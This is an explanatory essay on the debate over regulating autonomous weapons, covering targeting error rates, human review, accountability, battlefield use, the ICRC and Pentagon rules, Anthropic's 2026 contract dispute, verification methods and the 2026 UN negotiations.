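A police department can require that a person fire its robot's gun, but an army facing radio jamming or a salvo of missiles has reasons to let the machine fire by itself. Governments have argued for more than a decade about when that should be legal. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remote-controlled drone doesn't qualify if its pilot chooses every target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that an autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used against incoming missiles since 1980, can find, track and fire at them on its own. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives onto the source.

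The person who launches an autonomous weapon decides roughly where it will search and for what, but not which individual target it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Most arguments about restricting these weapons concern the consequences of this uncertainty.

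### Why a 99% accurate system can be wrong half the time

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Critics argue that machines will misjudge who may be attacked. If lawful targets are rare, even an accurate machine can be wrong about many of the people it identifies as targets.

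Suppose a weapon searches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets, and its software classifies 99% of each group correctly. It marks 99 of the 100 lawful targets. It also marks 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half of those it marks are civilians. In general,

civilian share of those marked = (1 − p) × f ÷ ((1 − p) × f + p × s)

where p is the share of people who are lawful targets, s is the share of lawful targets the system recognises, and f is the share of civilians it marks by mistake.

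| Lawful targets among the people searched | Civilians among those marked, 99% accuracy | Civilians among those marked, 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

An accuracy figure therefore means little until we know where the army will use the weapon. To keep civilians below 5% of the people it marks in the town, the system must mistakenly mark no more than about one in every 1,900 civilians.

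Defenders of these weapons can reply that armies needn't send them into towns. Along a trench line nearly everyone is a soldier, so the first row of the table applies. That argument works as long as the weapon stays there, but front lines move, and a drone that searches for hours may drift into a village. The example also rests on the assumption that a camera can see who is a lawful target. Soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded are no longer lawful targets, but they wear the same uniform as those still fighting. Tanks are much easier to identify as lawful targets because civilians don't drive them, although the weapon still has to detect a family sheltering behind one.

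### What a human check adds

Suppose a person reviews each of the 198 people the system marked. With ten minutes per case and a second source of information, the reviewer might reject 90% of the civilians and approve 95% of the lawful targets. About 94 lawful targets and 10 civilians would remain, so the civilian share would fall from 50% to under 10%, but the review would take 33 hours. With 20 seconds per case, the reviewer would finish in 66 minutes but might reject only 10% of the civilians. Even if the reviewer approved every lawful target, civilians would make up 47% of those approved.

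In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. His sources said they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants, called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined every target independently. People ordered and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But if the officers' account is right, an army can require human approval for every strike and still leave most of the decision to software.

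More time doesn't help a reviewer who has only the machine's own information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The system had a human in the loop, but the crew relied on that classification and launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen.

### Ronald Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that soldiers commit crimes because they are frightened, angry or avenging a friend, and that a robot has none of these motives.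 It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even if that means being destroyed. It can combine information from more sensors than a person can follow and record what the soldiers around it do.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a program that checks planned attacks against the laws of war and the army's orders and blocks any that would break them. Like the rule-checkers for household robots, it relies on sensors, so it fails if they have labelled a civilian as a soldier.

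In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress believed it was descending to attack them. In the Patriot case, people made the opposite mistake and trusted a machine that was wrong. We can't tell from history whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. The answer probably depends on the target, since machines are already better at tracking aircraft than at judging whether a man with a shovel is digging a trench or a grave.

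Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons, rather than a permanent ban, until they can obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. His argument applies only to crimes that soldiers commit in passion or by mistake, not to massacres that commanders order.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but it is harder to hold anyone criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian. The commander didn't choose the victim, the programmer may have written the software years earlier, and the manufacturer may be in another country. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a death caused by a malfunction would usually not qualify.

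The best reply to the objection that no one would be accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes is that the state remains legally responsible for what its forces do, however they do it. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it can't tell civilians from soldiers can also be personally guilty of a crime. The weapon's logs may be better evidence than the memories of frightened soldiers. The current system for holding soldiers accountable isn't strict. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none.

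Some responsibility still exists, but there is a gap in individual criminal responsibility. A law could narrow the gap by requiring a named commander to understand the weapon's tested limits before activating it, and by making it an offence to use the weapon outside those limits.

### One launch order, thousands of weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about how many autonomous weapons could be launched at once than about how accurate they are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that they can become weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise each one. An army needs about 10,000 pilots to fly 10,000 remote-controlled drones at once, but only one launch order if the drones are autonomous. At $1,000 each, the drones would cost $10 million, and if only one in ten killed someone, 1,000 people would die. Unlike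 a nuclear bomb, they could also be programmed to select victims by age, sex or face, and they could leave buildings standing.

People still have to build, arm and transport autonomous weapons. If a technician can prepare 100 drones a day, ten people would need ten days to prepare 10,000, so it is an exaggeration to say that one person could launch such an attack. Defenders can use nets, guns and interceptor drones. A state that wants to kill thousands of people already has artillery, but artillery needs far larger crews to kill the same number of separate victims, and any crew member might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. Large crews make a coup harder for the same reason.

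Russell's argument applies to small, cheap weapons that hunt people, but hardly to a naval gun or a million-dollar interceptor missile. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons. Criminals would ignore a treaty, but they would find fewer of these weapons to buy or steal if armies didn't order them by the hundred thousand.

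### When machines react to machines

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9% in minutes. A five-second pause in trading on one exchange stopped the fall, and prices mostly recovered within the hour. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, warns of a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons react to one another in the same way, with no equivalent of an exchange to pause them.

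Suppose two countries' armed patrol robots meet 200 times a day along a disputed border, and once in every 10,000 meetings a robot mistakes a turn for an attack and fires. That would cause about seven exchanges of fire a year that nobody ordered. If a person had to approve every shot and caught nine out of ten mistakes, there would be fewer than one a year. Rival armies can't test their systems together beforehand, so neither would know the real rate.

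One argument for unmanned aircraft is that governments forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Donald Trump called off the retaliation, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. The case supports using unmanned aircraft but not automating retaliation, because a person decided not to strike back.

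### Whether a machine should make the choice

Some opponents would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. After the first UN vote on autonomous weapons in 2023, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm might determine what is legal but never what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. On this view, a person about to be killed is owed a decision by someone who understands death and could choose mercy. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that we are "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

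Critics of the moral objection to autonomous weapons reply that nobody weighs the life of each person an artillery shell kills, and that a civilian who is killed is no better off because a human made the decision. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians, insisting on human decisions would mean more civilian deaths. No experiment can settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the way a person is killed matters apart from the number of deaths. The moral objection applies only to weapons aimed at people, so it gives no reason to forbid a gun that shoots down missiles.

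### Missiles, jamming and rivals who cheat

The military case for autonomy is strongest when the attack is fast. A ship's radar may first detect a low-flying missile at about 27 km. At 300 m/s, the missile arrives in 90 seconds. If 20 arrive together, an operator has 4.5 seconds for each, which is only enough time to agree with the computer. An autonomous defence is clearly better here, and it is unlikely to mistake civilians for a missile approaching at that speed. People on foot move far more slowly, so the need for speed justifies little autonomy in weapons used against them.

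Jamming is a harder case because it affects ordinary attack drones. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In that kind of attack, the pilot picks the target and the software steers the drone if the signal fails. The drone doesn't need to choose a different target, so jamming is a good reason for automatic steering but a much weaker one for automatic target selection. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't block, though the fibre limits the drones' range and can snag.

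The remaining objection is that rivals will cheat and honest states will lose. Landmines show why governments take this seriously. Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it because they feared Russia. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a more hopeful precedent, which all three great powers accepted before any army depended on such lasers. Autonomous weapons look more like mines than blinding lasers, because armies want them.

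A state that obeys a treaty while a rival cheats would lose less if the treaty were narrow. If the treaty allowed missile defences, automatic steering and autonomous weapons against tanks, the rival would gain only the ability to find and attack individual people automatically. That could matter to a small country facing massed infantry, but the disadvantage would be far greater under a complete ban. The fear of cheating is therefore a better argument for narrow rules than for no rules.

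### What armies have actually used

Autonomous weapons that target missiles and radars are decades old. There is much less public evidence of weapons that select people as targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said an operator had to choose the target.

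Software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack is widely used in Ukraine. In 2025 the American firm Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits that follow a moving target after a pilot has locked onto it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. This software goes further than steering. After a person chose the target, the drones, usually three, coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another.

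In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence claimed that a Russian drone, the V2U, uses an on-board AI computer to search for and select targets. Investigators can confirm from wreckage that the computer is there, but not that the drone chose its own targets in combat. Reports that Ukrainian drones "autonomously" identify targets are also ambiguous, because a drone that recognises a tank may then wait for its pilot to decide whether to attack.

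The evidence from 2026 hasn't settled this. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality", and Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, says weapons with autonomous capabilities have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. The evidence indicates that partial autonomy is widespread, but it doesn't yet establish that any army routinely lets machines choose which people to kill, though a software change may be enough to move from one to the other.

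### Bans, limits and national reviews

A complete ban on autonomous weapons, though the simplest rule to state, would outlaw the Phalanx and leave sailors with only seconds to stop each missile themselves. Even Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign on the issue, wants states to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others.

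The ICRC has proposed similar rules since 2021. It would prohibit weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people. Other weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, within limits on area, duration and number of attacks. They could operate only where civilians aren't present, and a person would have to be able to step in and switch them off. In a working paper for the summer 2026 UN session, the ICRC (2026) again recommended prohibiting weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature.

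These limits directly reduce the risk of misidentifying targets. If a drone may search 4 square kilometres for half an hour, a commander can check the area for civilians first, and the information will still be fairly accurate when the drone attacks. Nobody can be sure what a drone will encounter if it may search 400 square kilometres for six hours, which is 100 times the area for 12 times as long. Restricting targets to tanks and radars removes most of the risk of confusing civilians with soldiers.

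Armies will object that "military by nature" excludes many lawful targets. A civilian van full of ammunition is a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it, and in Ukraine both sides depend on such vans. Under the proposal, a person would have to choose each van. That would be a real military disadvantage, but the restriction is worth accepting because a machine is most likely to kill a family when it targets vans.

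Governments can review their own autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, calls for human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The weapons must pass realistic tests and stay within the time and area their commander intended. If they can't stay within those limits, they must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised defences against sudden missile attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

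The directive does not ban targeting people. The tests it requires could still prevent many accidents, and it already applies, whereas a treaty may take years. The directive's weakness is that the government checks its own compliance. Congress has asked for regular reports on approvals, but a rival country has no reason to trust them, and a future Pentagon leader can rewrite the directive without asking other countries.

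| Form of rule | What it forbids | What it still allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | all autonomous weapons | remote-controlled weapons | removes missile defences, so major powers won't join |
| ICRC proposal | unpredictable weapons and those that target people | attacks on tanks, radars and missiles, within limits | hard to verify, and excludes lawful targets such as supply vans |
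| National review, as in Directive 3000.09 | weapons that fail the government's own tests | any type of target the laws of war allow | officials can waive or rewrite it |
| Developer's terms | whatever the contract rules out | whatever another supplier permits | covers one company's products |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The last row of the table had its first serious test in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied them to the Pentagon under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make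 them more reliable.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms that might serve a foreign adversary. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

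The Pentagon's best argument was that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army uses lawful tools, and that no commander wants to argue with a vendor during a battle. But the Pentagon also said it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement. If so, the disputed term would have restricted it little. Anthropic's best argument was that a developer knows how its model fails. The laws of war may allow a weapon that its maker has good reason to think will misfire.

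OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day. According to the wording it published, its AI won't independently direct autonomous weapons when law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this promise adds little to the government's own rules.

A developer that refuses to supply AI for weapons can force a public argument and delay a particular use, but it can't restrict autonomous weapons in general, because another company can take the contract. Small attack drones also don't need a model like Claude, since they run much simpler vision software that many engineering teams can write.

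### What inspectors could check

Treaties on nuclear missiles rely partly on counting large objects. Autonomy is mostly software, so a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one can have the same motors, camera, processor and warhead.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inspection | whether there is a radio link, or a trigger circuit the computer can't reach | which software the weapon will run tomorrow |
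| Software fingerprint | whether today's program matches an approved version | how the AI behaves in every situation |
| Signed logs | who approved an attack, and how quickly | whether that person thought about it, or attacks missing from the log |
| Production limits | the number of large, expensive weapons | how cheap drones choose their targets |
| Export controls | who buys specialised parts directly | purchases through middlemen, or ordinary chips |

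To test whether a drone can attack autonomously, inspectors could cut its radio link over a range with dummy targets. If it attacks a dummy that nobody selected, it is autonomous, but if it doesn't, the owner may have switched that mode off. Inspectors don't need to check every drone if they can reliably recognise forbidden software. If 1% of 10,000 drones carry it and inspectors always recognise it, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. Sampling is of little use, however, if the owner can install new software the day after the inspection.

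If each weapon's trigger were wired to a separate transmitter, as a city could require for police robots, anyone trying to evade a restriction on autonomous weapons would have to rewire every weapon. But armies want drones that can still attack when their signals are jammed, and such a circuit would prevent that.

Logs are more useful after a suspicious attack than as a routine check. An army won't show an enemy its records during a war, but it could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body and reveal the log later. Investigators could then tell whether anyone had altered it. They could also see from the timing whether an operator had meaningfully reviewed each attack, which would not be the case if the operator had approved 500 attacks at intervals of two seconds.

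Production limits could work for large armed aircraft or ships, which can be seen in satellite images and budgets, but they would not work for small drones, which Ukraine makes by the million. Comparing the number of drones with the number of pilots doesn't help much, because one pilot can use up hundreds of drones, one after another. Export controls add cost and delay, but Russia's V2U drone reportedly contained an American-designed Nvidia processor despite sanctions.

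No government could therefore be confident of detecting a secret programme. A treaty would have to work like most of the laws of war, through military training, national courts and investigations after attacks. This would be weak protection against a government determined to cheat, but it would still influence what law-abiding armies buy and what their manufacturers build.

### Where the UN talks stand

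The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on the subject don't bind anyone.

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. Russia objected that the resolution would undermine the expert group already working on the subject (United Nations, 2023). Kmentt (2026) explains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that Austria and its partners went to the Assembly partly because many countries, especially in Asia, haven't joined the convention.

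Support has stayed high without growing. The committee vote was 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and its report of the year before. The full Assembly then adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In that resolution, the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States opposed it, after voting for the first resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

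Meanwhile, the convention's expert group had spent three years on those elements. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's December 2025 draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The ICRC (2026) called the definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference that the report contains a definition, prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

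An unofficial machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows how far apart governments remained. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on human control. France listed open questions that matter for any working rule, including whether a modified weapon needs a new legal review and how far a system may change its own mission.

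Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to decide what human control means. The United States welcomed the definition but asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. China supported further rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty. It had earlier proposed banning weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon had to meet all five criteria, the ban would cover few weapons. Israel has long argued that existing law is enough.

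For the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

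The conference closed early on 21 November 2026. The expert group now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to binding rules was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. Both descriptions are fair, because states have moved from listing elements of an instrument to drafting one, but every government that opposed a treaty keeps its veto.

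States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned the preparatory meeting against moving them out of the convention, and Britain, India and South Korea also prefer to keep them there. A separate treaty could contain the ICRC's full prohibitions because no opponent could block it, but it would bind only the states that joined. A protocol agreed inside the convention might include the armies that matter most, but it would have to leave out whatever the United States, Russia and Israel refuse to accept by 2028.
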